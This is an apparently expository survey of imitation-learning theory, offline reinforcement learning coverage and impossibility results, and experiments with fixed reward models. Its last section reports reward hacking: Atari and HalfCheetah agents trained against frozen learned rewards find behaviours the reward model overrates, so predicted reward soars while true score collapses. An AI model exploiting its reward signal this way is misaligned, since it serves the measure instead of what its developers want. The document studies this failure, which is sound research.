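DAgger needs an expert who is available during training, and behavior cloning remained the most widely used approach. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reexamined how badly behavior cloning depends on the length of the task. The quadratic bound still holds, so a policy with a per-step error of e can still lose T²e, but they asked how many demonstrations the learner needs to avoid ending up with such a policy.

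With n demonstrations and a class of |Π| policies, the per-step error is of order log|Π|/n. The older analysis multiplied this by T to bound the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in the run, then by T again to bound the resulting loss. Foster and colleagues removed the first multiplication by treating each demonstration as a single example. The probability of a disagreement anywhere in a run is then also of order log|Π|/n, regardless of the run's length. For example, at the fork, a policy that turns right contradicts every demonstration, so a learner that can choose a policy consistent with all of them will not choose that one.

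Their method is the one already in common use. It minimizes the logarithmic loss, that is, it picks the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. For a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.4% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and regret grows linearly with T. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, regret does not grow with T at all.

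The result assumes realizability, meaning that the class contains the expert's policy. It also assumes that log|Π| does not grow with T, which usually holds if the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a language model. If each step has its own separate policy, log|Π| is proportional to T and the quadratic growth returns. In that case, DAgger improves on cloning if mistakes are recoverable. With shared parameters, however, Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm, interactive or not, can do better than order T/n on every problem, even if mistakes are recoverable.

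The third assumption is that the expert is deterministic. If the expert chooses at random among actions, regret falls only as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows with T², even for interactive methods. The growth is again linear in T if no single action changes the expert's expected return by more than a constant.

Regret can also grow more slowly when the learner knows exactly how actions change the state. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that in this setting, with a deterministic expert and a finite number of states, regret grows with T^1.5 instead of T². At T = 100, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

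Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate expert networks with the same architecture, so realizability held by design. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average return stayed the same at every task length. Regret hardly changed between 50 and 500 steps for a simulated walking robot, and it fell slightly with length in the Atari game BeamRider. But it grew with length when a small language model had to close nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert's increasing complexity. The expert network's weights also grew with task length, which suggests that longer strings required a richer class of policies.

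Outside such experiments, realizability often fails. If the best policy in the class still disagrees with the expert at a rate of e₀ per step, cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements can lose an amount of order R × T × e₀, which brings back the factor of T. This may be one reason DAgger helped so much in the racing game, where a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image could hardly have matched a human driver exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out more generally that a robot whose sensors or body differ from a human's must make some mistakes, and that only interaction with the environment can show which ones compound.

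### Continuous actions

All these bounds depend on how often two policies choose different actions. That measure makes sense for words or button presses but not for steering angles or motor torques, where a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact samples, a learner can come within about 1/n of such a function, but its expected rate of disagreement is still 100%, so e = 1 and the quadratic bound guarantees nothing.

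Low imitation error does not guarantee low cost, even when error is measured as the distance between actions. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which an algorithm can make the distance between the learned and expert actions on the expert's states shrink at a rate ε_n as the number of demonstrations grows. For every learning algorithm of a certain kind, the family includes a problem on which running the learned policy for T steps has a cost of at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ × ε_n, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

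The environments are smooth and *exponentially stable*, meaning the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor per step, both without control and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner does not know the dynamics and cannot interact with the environment. It must return a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, and any random noise in the policy must be independent of that state. The proof places no other restriction on the algorithm, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning with access to the cost function.

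A one-dimensional example shows how imitation can destabilize a stable system. Let x be the deviation from the intended path. In system A, the next deviation is 0.9x plus the action, and the expert chooses −0.5x, which leaves 0.4x. In system B, the action is subtracted instead, so the expert chooses +0.5x and again leaves 0.4x. But using the policy of A's expert in system B gives 0.9x + 0.5x = 1.4x, so the deviation grows by 40% per step. The actual construction is more elaborate, but it also has two systems whose experts would each destabilize the other system, and too little data to tell the systems apart. Taking no action would be safe in both, since both are stable on their own, but it would not reproduce the expert's actions.

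If the environment is not guaranteed to be stable on its own, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever form its policy takes. A learner that also knows the dynamics can avoid this growth by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. Plain behavior cloning can also avoid it if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the states.

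Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth. Both proofs assume the system is stable while the expert controls it.

*Action chunking* means that the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. It requires an environment that is stable even without feedback, as many robot arms are once a low-level controller tracks the commanded position. The policy does not react to its own deviations within a chunk, so the system has time to damp them. Because such a policy does not depend on the current state alone, the lower bound for stable environments does not apply. In simulations of their hard system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing chunks of four or eight actions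 accumulated less error than executing one action at a time.

For environments that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose. Unlike in DAgger, the expert does not need to see what the learner does. In tests on a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more advanced interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than plain noise because its early policies were so bad that they reached unhelpful states.

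These results also show a limit of density ratios as a measure of coverage. The expert's demonstrations cover the expert's policy perfectly, with a density ratio of 1 everywhere, but they can be useless for learning how to stay near the expert's path.

### Imitation compared with reward optimization

In both behavior cloning and the optimization of a learned reward, error is measured on one distribution but lowers performance on another. The table below compares the bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. C(π⋆) and C(π̂) are again the coverage coefficients of the best policy and the chosen one, and the cloning column assumes a finite set of actions and a deterministic expert.

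| | Behavior cloning | Optimizing a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner predicts | The expert's action | The reward of each case |
| Where the developer measures error | States that the expert visits | The training distribution |
| Where errors reduce the return | States that the learned policy visits | Cases of the best policy and of the chosen policy |
| Standard of comparison | The expert | The best policy |
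| Bound on regret after one step | e | [C(π⋆) + C(π̂)] × Error |
| Bound on regret after T steps | T²e | T × [C(π⋆) + C(π̂)] × Error |

The cloning bound contains no density ratio. A cloned policy can leave the expert's states only by disagreeing with the expert on one of them, so its error there also limits how often it strays. If e is zero, it never strays and its regret is zero. A reward model's error does not limit where the optimized policy can go, so even a model with zero error on its training distribution can lead to the largest possible regret.

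Imitation and reward optimization differ even over a single step, where errors cannot compound. In the earlier example with two responses, a policy that imitated the training data exactly would give the worthless response once in 10,000 prompts, for a regret of 0.0001. The optimizer gave it every time, for a regret of 1. Nothing in an imitator's training favors the states where it is wrong, whereas reward optimization favors the responses that the reward model overrates.

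More data of the same kind therefore reduces a cloned policy's error, and with it the drift, at least if the policy class contains the expert. For a reward model, it can reduce the average error without changing regret. Collecting new reward labels on the learner's own outputs corresponds to DAgger's third step.

Language models are trained both by imitation and with a learned reward. The imitation stage usually uses the logarithmic loss, discrete tokens and the same parameters at every position. Foster and colleagues' bounds are favorable under these conditions, although human writers are not deterministic and a model may not be able to represent them exactly. Imitation trains a model only to match its examples, so developers who want better answers than those in the data turn to a learned reward. No expert's behavior then limits how far the policy moves from the data.

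## Offline reinforcement learning: coverage bounds and impossibility results, 2003 to 2021

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and has to find a good policy without trying anything out. Chen and colleagues name clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as areas where new data are expensive or risky to collect. The regret bounds for learned rewards assumed that the optimizer knows where each action leads. An offline learner has to estimate these dynamics as well as the rewards, and both estimates can be wrong where records are scarce. Since the early 2000s, theorists have studied how much coverage the records must provide and what other conditions offline learning requires.

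### Fitted Q-iteration

Most of this theory concerns the *Q-function*. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. An agent that knows Q⋆ can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state, even if it knows nothing about the dynamics. The function satisfies the Bellman equation

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′)],

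where s′ is the next state. Write Tf for the result of putting any other function f into the right-hand side. The equation then reads Q⋆ = TQ⋆.

A developer can fit a reward model to observed scores, but no record contains the value Q⋆(s, a). *Fitted Q-iteration* gets around this by computing labels from its own previous guess:

1. The learner picks any function f₀ from a class F, such as the functions that a given neural network can represent.
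2. For each record, it computes the target r + γ max over a′ of f₀(s′, a′).
3. It fits a new function f₁ from F to these targets by least squares.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with f₁ in place of f₀, and so on.
5. After k rounds, it returns the policy that picks the action with the highest f_k in each state.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace fitted Q-iteration to a 2005 paper by Ernst and colleagues and note that DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games, is close to fitted Q-iteration with a neural network. If every fit were exact, the largest gap between f_k and Q⋆ would shrink by a factor of γ per round. With γ = 0.99, reducing the gap to 1% of its initial size would take 459 rounds.

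Searching directly for a function f whose value f(s, a) is close to r + γ max f(s′, a′) on all records fails when transitions are random. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to one of two final states, worth 0 and 1. Without discounting, the action's true value is 1/2, which always differs by 1/2 from the value of the next state. A learner can reduce the total squared difference by moving the values of the final states closer together. If the action and the two final states are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the final states values of 1/6 and 5/6. More data does not help, because the objective penalizes the true function for the randomness of the environment. Fitted Q-iteration avoids the problem by holding the targets fixed while it fits the next function.

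### The coverage bound

Rémi Munos published error bounds for methods of this kind in 2003, and Munos and Csaba Szepesvári followed with finite-sample bounds in 2008. Let e be the largest root-mean-square gap in any round between the fitted function f_k and the exact update Tf_{k−1} on the training distribution. Let C be the all-policy coverage coefficient. Chen and Jiang compute C separately for each time step and include policies whose rule changes between steps.

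Take any distribution of cases that some policy can reach. The gap between f_k and Q⋆ on this distribution has two sources. The fit in round k contributes at most √C × e, by the same change of measure as for reward models. The error of f_{k−1} contributes at most γ times its own gap, on the distribution of next states and actions. Some policy reaches that distribution too, so the argument applies again. Repeating it gives

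√C × e × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = √C × e / (1 − γ),

plus a remainder that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. At each step, the final policy loses at most the amount by which f_k underrates the best action plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Adding these losses over the whole run brings in a second factor of 1/(1 − γ):

Regret ≤ 2√C × e / (1 − γ)² + remainder.

With known dynamics and a learned reward, the corresponding bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The second factor appears here because errors in one round's values enter the next round's targets. For γ = 0.99 and C = 100, the bound here multiplies the fitting error by 200,000, compared with 2,000 when the dynamics are known. The largest possible return is 100 in both cases.

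Chen and Jiang also work out how many records the method needs. For regret to be at most a fraction α of the largest possible return, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number is of order

C × log(|F|/δ) / (α² (1 − γ)⁴).

With a million candidate functions, γ = 0.9, C = 20, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula without its constant gives about 340 million records. Halving the regret takes four times as much data under this formula. It took 16 times as much in the closely related setting of Munos and Szepesvári, which allowed infinite function classes.

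The bound requires small fitting errors. In round k, the regression estimates Tf_{k−1}, so the class F must contain Tf_{k−1} or a function close to it. Because the functions produced in each round aren't known in advance, the theory assumes that Tf is in F for every f in F. This condition, called *Bellman completeness*, is stronger than realizability, which requires only that F contain Q⋆.

A developer who doubts that a class is realizable can enlarge it, for example by using a bigger network, but this can make a complete class incomplete. The class that contains only Q⋆ is complete, since TQ⋆ = Q⋆. If we add one wrong function f, the class is complete only if it also contains Tf, T(Tf), and so on.

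### Two worlds with the same data

A simple argument shows that bounds like these need some coverage condition, whatever the algorithm, so the coverage coefficient is not just a weakness of the proofs.

Suppose there is one state and two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1/2, and the data contain many records of A but none of B. Action B gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Both worlds produce the same data, so an algorithm must choose B with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret is (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, which add up to 1/2, so the regret is at least 1/4 in at least one world. An algorithm that does not randomize has a regret of 1/2 in one of them. These bounds hold for any number of records of A and any amount of computing power.

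The argument also works if B is merely rare. Let the data contain B with probability 1/C, so that its density ratio is C. The probability that B is missing from n records is (1 − 1/C)ⁿ, and when it is missing, the two worlds again look the same. In at least one of them, therefore,

expected regret ≥ (1 − 1/C)ⁿ / 4.

For C = 10,000, this is 0.23 with 1,000 records and 0.09 with 10,000. It becomes negligible only when n is several times C.

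A single record of B has so far been enough to identify the better action, but the learner needs many if rewards are noisy. Let A still give a reward of 1/2, and let B give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in the first world and 0.4 in the second, and otherwise 0. The wrong choice now lowers expected reward by 0.1. The best rule is to choose B if it gave a reward of 1 in more than half of its records. This rule is wrong 27% of the time after 10 records of B and 2% of the time after 100. With C = 10,000, collecting 100 records of B takes about a million records in total. In general, detecting a difference of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² records of B, and thus C/ε² records overall. Equivalently, no algorithm can avoid regret of order √(C/n) with n records in total.

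Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this rate for a single state with any number of actions when C⋆, the coefficient for the best action alone, is at least 2. If C⋆ is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data. A learner given this information can pick the most common action, and its chance of error falls exponentially with n.

For several prompts, they show that the unavoidable regret is of order

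√(S(C⋆ − 1)/n) + S/n,

where S is the number of prompts and logarithmic factors are left out. With 1,000 prompts and a million records, this is about 0.064 for C⋆ = 5. When C⋆ = 1, all the data come from the best policy, so the first term disappears and only 0.001 remains. The remaining term comes from rare prompts that may not appear in the data at all. Imitating the data is then as good as any other method.

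These are *minimax* lower bounds, meaning that for a given amount of data and quality of coverage, every algorithm does at least this badly on some problem. An algorithm can still do better on a particular problem. In the example, always choosing A gives zero regret in the second world.

### The minimax bound for a table of states

When the dynamics are unknown, the same reasoning gives a bound for problems with S states and a separate estimate for each of them. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved one in 2021, and Chen and colleagues give a version stated in numbers of records. If n is below a constant times

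S × C⋆ / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

then for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret exceeds ε with probability at least 1/4. The theorem holds for C⋆ above 2, more than 12 states, γ of at least 2/3 and small enough ε.

The construction explains each factor. All states but one give a reward of 1 per step. In each of these states, one of the two actions makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there, and the learner has to find out which. The answer for one state reveals almost nothing about the others. Only about 1/C⋆ of the records come from these states, so each state has about n/(S × C⋆) of them, which accounts for the factors S and C⋆.

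The other factors come from the number of records that each state needs. Under both actions, the agent leaves with probability close to 1 − γ. The two probabilities differ by an amount of order (1 − γ)²ε. This tiny difference changes the return by about ε, because the agent gets another chance to leave at every step. To detect a difference between two probabilities, a learner needs roughly the variance of a single observation divided by the squared difference. The variance here is about 1 − γ, so the number is of order

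(1 − γ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) = 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Making the horizon 1/(1 − γ) ten times longer therefore requires 1,000 times as many records for the same ε. But the largest possible return also grows tenfold, so keeping regret at the same fraction of that return requires only ten times as many records.

The bound requires the data to cover only the best policy. Pessimistic algorithms, which score each choice by its lowest plausible value given the data, achieve this bound up to logarithmic factors. But the bound includes a factor of S, the number of states, which is too large when states are images or texts. Researchers hoped to replace S with log|F|, where |F| is the size of a function class that generalizes across states, as in the bound for fitted Q-iteration.

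### Environments that no dataset can cover

In the two-worlds argument, the failure arises because the data are missing an action. Chen and Jiang show that in some environments, no choice of data can prevent such failures.

In their example, the agent starts at the root of a tree and takes one of two actions at each of H levels, so the tree has 2ᴴ leaves. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one leaf, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. With 30 levels, the tree has about a billion leaves. Any training distribution must give some leaf a probability of at most one in a billion, so the all-policy coefficient is enormous. A learner needs on the order of 2ᴴ/ε² records to find the better leaf, even if it can choose each action after seeing the results of the previous ones.

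Coverage is the only condition that fails, and it fails because of the environment. Realizability and completeness hold, and the function class is too small to explain the difficulty. It has one Q-function for each possible position of the better leaf, so the logarithm of its size is only about 21 for 30 levels.

Other environments are easier to cover. Chen and Jiang consider a maze in which the agent sees a camera image instead of its position. The number of possible images may be enormous, but the images depend only on the agent's cell. A suitable mixture of policies then gives a coefficient of at most the number of cells times the number of actions, which is 200 for 50 cells and 4 actions.

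Chen and Jiang conjectured that, without completeness, no algorithm can learn efficiently even if the data cover all policies well and F contains Q⋆. They could not prove this, but they found out why a proof would be difficult. The usual way to prove a lower bound is to list a large set of possible environments and show that a learner cannot tell them apart from the data. But a learner that has the list can compute the Q-function of every environment on it, along with the update of each of these functions under every other environment. This gives it everything that completeness would provide. It then needs on the order of C × log|M| / (α² (1 − γ)⁴) records, where |M| is the number of environments on the list. A lower bound therefore has to involve so many environments that log|M| is huge, while the number of different Q-functions stays small.

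### Exponential lower bounds with linear values

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied a seemingly favorable setting. Each state-action pair has a known vector of d features, the Q-function of every policy is linear in these features, and the data cover the features as evenly as possible. If the task has only one step, ordinary least squares predicts accurately for every state-action pair, including those absent from the data. But with H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records to estimate the value of a policy.

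Let m = d/2, and let each level have m ordinary states and one special state. The data contain only the ordinary states, in equal proportions. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state at the next level, and the second leads to the corresponding ordinary state at that level. From the special state, both actions lead to the next special state.

The features of the special state are the sum of the ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by √m. Because values are linear in the features, the special state is worth √m times as much as taking the first action in an ordinary state on the same level. Taking that action leads to the special state of the next level, so the value grows by a factor of √m with each level up from the bottom.

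At the bottom level, the ordinary states give rewards of +1 or −1, and the average reward is either 0 or m^(−H/2). After H levels of amplification, the value of the special state at the top is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The learner has to distinguish these cases using only rewards that are +1 or −1 with equal or almost equal probability. With m = 10 and H = 10, the average reward is either 0 or 0.00001, and telling the two apart takes about 10 billion records.

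The same difficulty affects the search for a good policy. Suppose the agent can choose at the start between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this environment. Entering is worth 0 or 1, so the learner cannot choose well without knowing which.

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the result holds even if someone who knows all the possible environments chooses the best dataset for the problem in advance, and the learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for each state-action pair in it, as if it had infinitely many samples of that pair.

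The agent again has a safe action with a return of 0.5. Every other action is a vector of length at most 1 with no negative coordinates. A hidden vector w of length 1 determines the probability that the episode continues after each of these actions. In half of the possible worlds, the vector actions never give a reward. In the other half, they give a reward only if they point almost exactly in the direction of w, and repeatedly playing w gives a return of 1. The optimal Q-function is linear in every world.

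The region around w is so small that a dataset would need exponentially many actions to be sure of including one inside it. Without one, the learner cannot tell whether w yields a reward. For γ = 0.99 and vectors with 21 coordinates, Zanette's bound gives more than 10¹³ actions. A learner that can choose its actions based on earlier results needs only 22 trials. It works out w from the transition probabilities of a few actions, then plays w to see whether it yields a reward.

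Both constructions rely on poor coverage, as measured by density ratios. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the special states never appear in the data, so the density ratio at those states is infinite. In Zanette's problem, no dataset can keep the ratios bounded. Covering the features evenly was not an adequate substitute for bounded density ratios, and Chen and Jiang's question remained open.

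### Good coverage and a class of two functions

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). They constructed problems with S states and two actions in which the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and F contains only two functions, one of which is the correct Q-function for every policy. Any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) records has regret proportional to 1/(1 − γ) on some of these problems. Because S can be arbitrarily large, coverage and realizability do not guarantee low regret with any fixed number of records.

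The agent makes only one real decision, at the start. Action 1 leads to a state that gives a reward of 3/8 per step forever. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, which Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call *planted*. From a planted state, the agent moves with probability q to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise to one that gives no reward. The learner must find out whether q is above or below 3/8.

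It could easily do so if it knew which states were planted. But the data draw evenly on all intermediate states, including the unplanted ones, which no policy can reach. From these, the process moves to a third final state Z, whose reward never appears in the data, or to the state that pays nothing. There are two kinds of world:

| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
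| Probability q of moving from a planted state to the state that pays 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of moving from an unplanted state to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of records that end in the state that pays 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of records that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of records that end in the state that pays nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better action at the start | 1 | 2 |

The overall frequencies are the same in both kinds of world, so a learner can tell the worlds apart only by seeing the same intermediate state more than once. For example, the probability that two records starting from the same state both end in the state with reward 1 is 1/32 in the first kind of world and 1/16 in the second. Such repeats are rare if there are many more states than records. Records of the first step reveal some planted states, but they are useful only if the same states also appear elsewhere in the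 data.

Data from states that no policy can reach are harmful here. If the records came only from reachable states, all the intermediate states in them would be planted, and the learner could read off q directly. The coverage coefficient does not reflect this problem, because it requires enough data on every reachable case but does not limit the amount of irrelevant data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this *over-coverage*. A learner that can interact with the environment can try action 2 repeatedly and average the rewards, and the number of trials it needs does not depend on S.

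In practice, data usually come from policies that someone has run, so they contain no unreachable states. A second theorem covers this case by replacing Z with more layers of planted and unplanted states, so that the agent reaches the informative reward only with exponentially small probability. The number of records must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

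### What completeness adds

In both the linear construction and the planted one, completeness would have made learning possible, and both violate it.

In the construction of Wang and colleagues, suppose the learner has a candidate value v for the special state at some level. Taking the first action in an ordinary state one level up leads to this special state and pays nothing, so its updated value is v. The special state one level up has a reward R of its own, so its updated value is R + v. Linearity requires the second number to be √m times the first:

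R + v = √m × v.

Only the correct value of v satisfies this equation, and realizability requires no more than that. Completeness requires the updated values to be linear for every candidate v, including incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under completeness, the number of records needed is polynomial in d and H.

The same paper shows that error can be bounded without completeness if the distribution shift is small. The bound includes the product of the shift coefficients at each step. Over 50 steps, this product is about 117 if each coefficient is 1.1 and about 10¹⁵ if each is 2. The bound therefore stays small only if the coefficients are very close to 1 or the task is short.

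In the planted construction, the class has only two functions because all intermediate states have the same value within any one world. But updating a function from one kind of world under the dynamics of the other kind gives planted states three times the value of unplanted ones. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible choice of planted states. With 1,000 intermediate states, 250 of them planted, there are about 10²⁴² choices. The natural logarithm of this number is about 559, and it grows in proportion to the number of states. The bound for fitted Q-iteration contains log|F|, so it again depends on the number of states, S.

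Other assumptions can take the place of completeness. Xie and Jiang (2021) show that realizability is enough under a stronger coverage condition, which also bounds the ratio of each next state's probability to its probability in the data. Z violates this condition in the planted construction. Realizability and ordinary all-policy coverage are also enough if the dynamics are deterministic. A learner can then directly minimize the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, because the variance that otherwise distorts this objective is zero.

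### Which results apply to learned rewards

Training a reward model for a language model involves fewer unknowns than offline reinforcement learning in general, because the dynamics are known and only the reward has to be learned from data. The impossibility results can be grouped by what the learner cannot find out.

| Result | What the data do not reveal | If the dynamics are known |
|---|---|---|
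| Two worlds with an unseen or rare action | The reward of that action | Still holds |
| Chen and Jiang's tree | Which leaf pays more | Still holds |
| Minimax bound for a table of states | Transition probabilities | Does not apply |
| Wang and colleagues | Small average rewards at the last step | Still holds, unless the rewards themselves are linear in the features |
| Zanette | Whether the actions near w pay | Still holds if someone chose the data before learning the dynamics |
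| Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Transition probabilities of the planted states | Does not apply |

The tabular bound does not apply because it assumes the learner already knows the reward function. If the learner also knew the transition probabilities, it could compute the best policy without any data. Likewise, a learner that knows the transition probabilities in the planted construction knows q and is uncertain only about the reward of Z, which no policy can reach.

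The two linear results are less clear-cut. In each, the paired worlds share the same transitions and differ only in their rewards, so telling the learner the dynamics after the data are collected does not help. In Zanette's problem, however, someone who knew the dynamics beforehand would know w and could include it in the data. The result of Wang and colleagues depends on assuming linear values but not linear rewards, whereas a developer normally makes assumptions about the reward itself. If the reward is linear in features that the data cover evenly, regression at each step recovers it everywhere.

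With known dynamics, realizability and all-policy coverage are therefore enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of a reward model fitted by least squares is of order log(|F|/δ)/n. Putting this into the regret bound for a learned reward gives a requirement of order

C × log(|F|/δ) / α²

records for a regret of at most a fraction α of the largest return. The horizon no longer appears. In the earlier example, with C = 20 and a million candidate functions, the number falls from about 340 million to about 34,000, again leaving out constants.

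The coefficient C remains, and it is enormous for a language model, whose possible responses are the leaves of a tree with tens of thousands of branches at every node. A reward model can do better than the lower bound for the tree only if it can generalize from some responses to others.

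## Experiments with fixed reward models, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, five groups of researchers tested how well trained reward models generalize by holding a learned reward fixed and training policies against it. All five found cases in which the policy turned out badly. Poor coverage can explain such a failure, but so can other faults in the reward model:

- Noisy labels: the people or programs that compare behaviors make mistakes, and the reward model fits them.
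- Limited capacity: the network is too small to represent the true reward, so realizability fails.
- Wrong features: the network relies on something that merely accompanies good behavior in the data, such as the length of an answer.

These causes can combine. A reward model that rewards length rather than quality does little harm as long as longer answers are better, as they may be in the training data. It becomes harmful when the policy writes answers longer than any in the data. To isolate the effect of coverage, an experiment has to change which cases receive labels while keeping the network and the number and accuracy of the labels the same.

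### Pong without fresh labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing the agents the score. The reward model learned from a labeler's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. As the agent improved, the labeler compared clips of its new behavior. In one variation, the team collected all the comparisons before training the agent.

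This variation performed poorly. In Pong, where a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball, the method scored about 20 out of a possible 21 with fresh labels. Without them, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they kept up endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the policy's changing occupancy, which left the reward model with only part of the true reward. An untrained player loses almost every point, so the early clips probably showed many missed balls and hardly any winning shots. A reward model that penalized misses and ignored winning shots would have fitted those clips well.

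This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of coverage. A program produced the labels from the true score, so they contained no mistakes. Both versions used the same network and inputs, and about the same number of labels. However, the standard version also changed the reward function during training, so its agent never had a fixed target to exploit. The Atari results are also averages of only three runs.

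### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward models that had already produced good agents. They first trained each agent and its reward model together, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of the agent's behavior. The labeled clips covered less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps. They then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

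The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviors that the reward model overrated. During joint training, such behavior soon appeared in the clips sent for labeling, and the next reward-model update corrected the mistake.

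How well a reward model fit the comparisons did not predict whether it would fail when frozen. Ibarz and colleagues compared each model's training loss with the lowest loss possible given the number of ties. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times this minimum, yet the frozen model caused no collapse. It detected important events such as crashes, though it missed small differences in speed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the frozen models failed even though their loss stayed fairly close to the minimum.

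The labels again came from the true score, which rules out labeling mistakes. But comparisons carry little information about the size of a reward, since comparing scores of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The learned rewards also matched the true score less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, and Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. The frozen models therefore had faults even on play similar to their training data, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these faults from those of poor coverage.

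### Why a reward model can fail a new policy

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, first presented at a workshop in 2022, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied what makes such retraining fail. They call the policy trained alongside the reward model the *sampler*, because it supplies the clips, and they call a new policy trained on the finished reward model the *relearner*.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied the sampler's total training time from 1 million to 8 million steps but always collected 2,000 comparisons. For each training time, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. Samplers performed better with more training, but the relearners performed worse. With 8 million steps, most of the compared clips showed good running, while with 1 million they were spread more evenly from bad to good.

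A reward model can be good enough for the sampler but not for the relearner. For example, the finished model might give running a score of 10 and standing still a score of 12, because few comparisons involve standing still. The sampler learned to run under an earlier, more accurate version of the model, and it keeps running because small changes to its gait do not lead back through standing still. A relearner starts with random movements, finds that standing still scores higher, and stops there. The sampler's good performance shows only that the reward model works for the behaviors the sampler went through during training. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so early comparisons could drop out of its data.

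McKinney and colleagues' second test shows the effect of missing coverage. The agent moves on a 20-by-20 grid, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and it earns reward for staying inside. Samplers stayed inside, so the comparisons gave little information about the cells outside, and a single reward network sometimes gave some of those cells very high values. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The team then averaged the rewards of five networks, which lowered the spurious peaks because they differ between networks, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

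The grid test isolates the effect of coverage better than the HalfCheetah test does. HalfCheetah's true reward is simple enough for the network to represent, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause. However, the program drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which makes them almost random when two clips are of similar quality. The concentrated data may therefore have been less informative as well as narrower. In the grid test, the network's input identified only the agent's cell, so there was no misleading visual feature to learn, and the team computed the relearner's policy directly instead of training it. Poor coverage left the values outside the data undetermined, and the network's arbitrary outputs there determined whether the relearner failed.

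Longer sampler training did not always hurt relearners. On a smaller grid with a single goal, the learned reward function moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, but their performance did not get noticeably worse.

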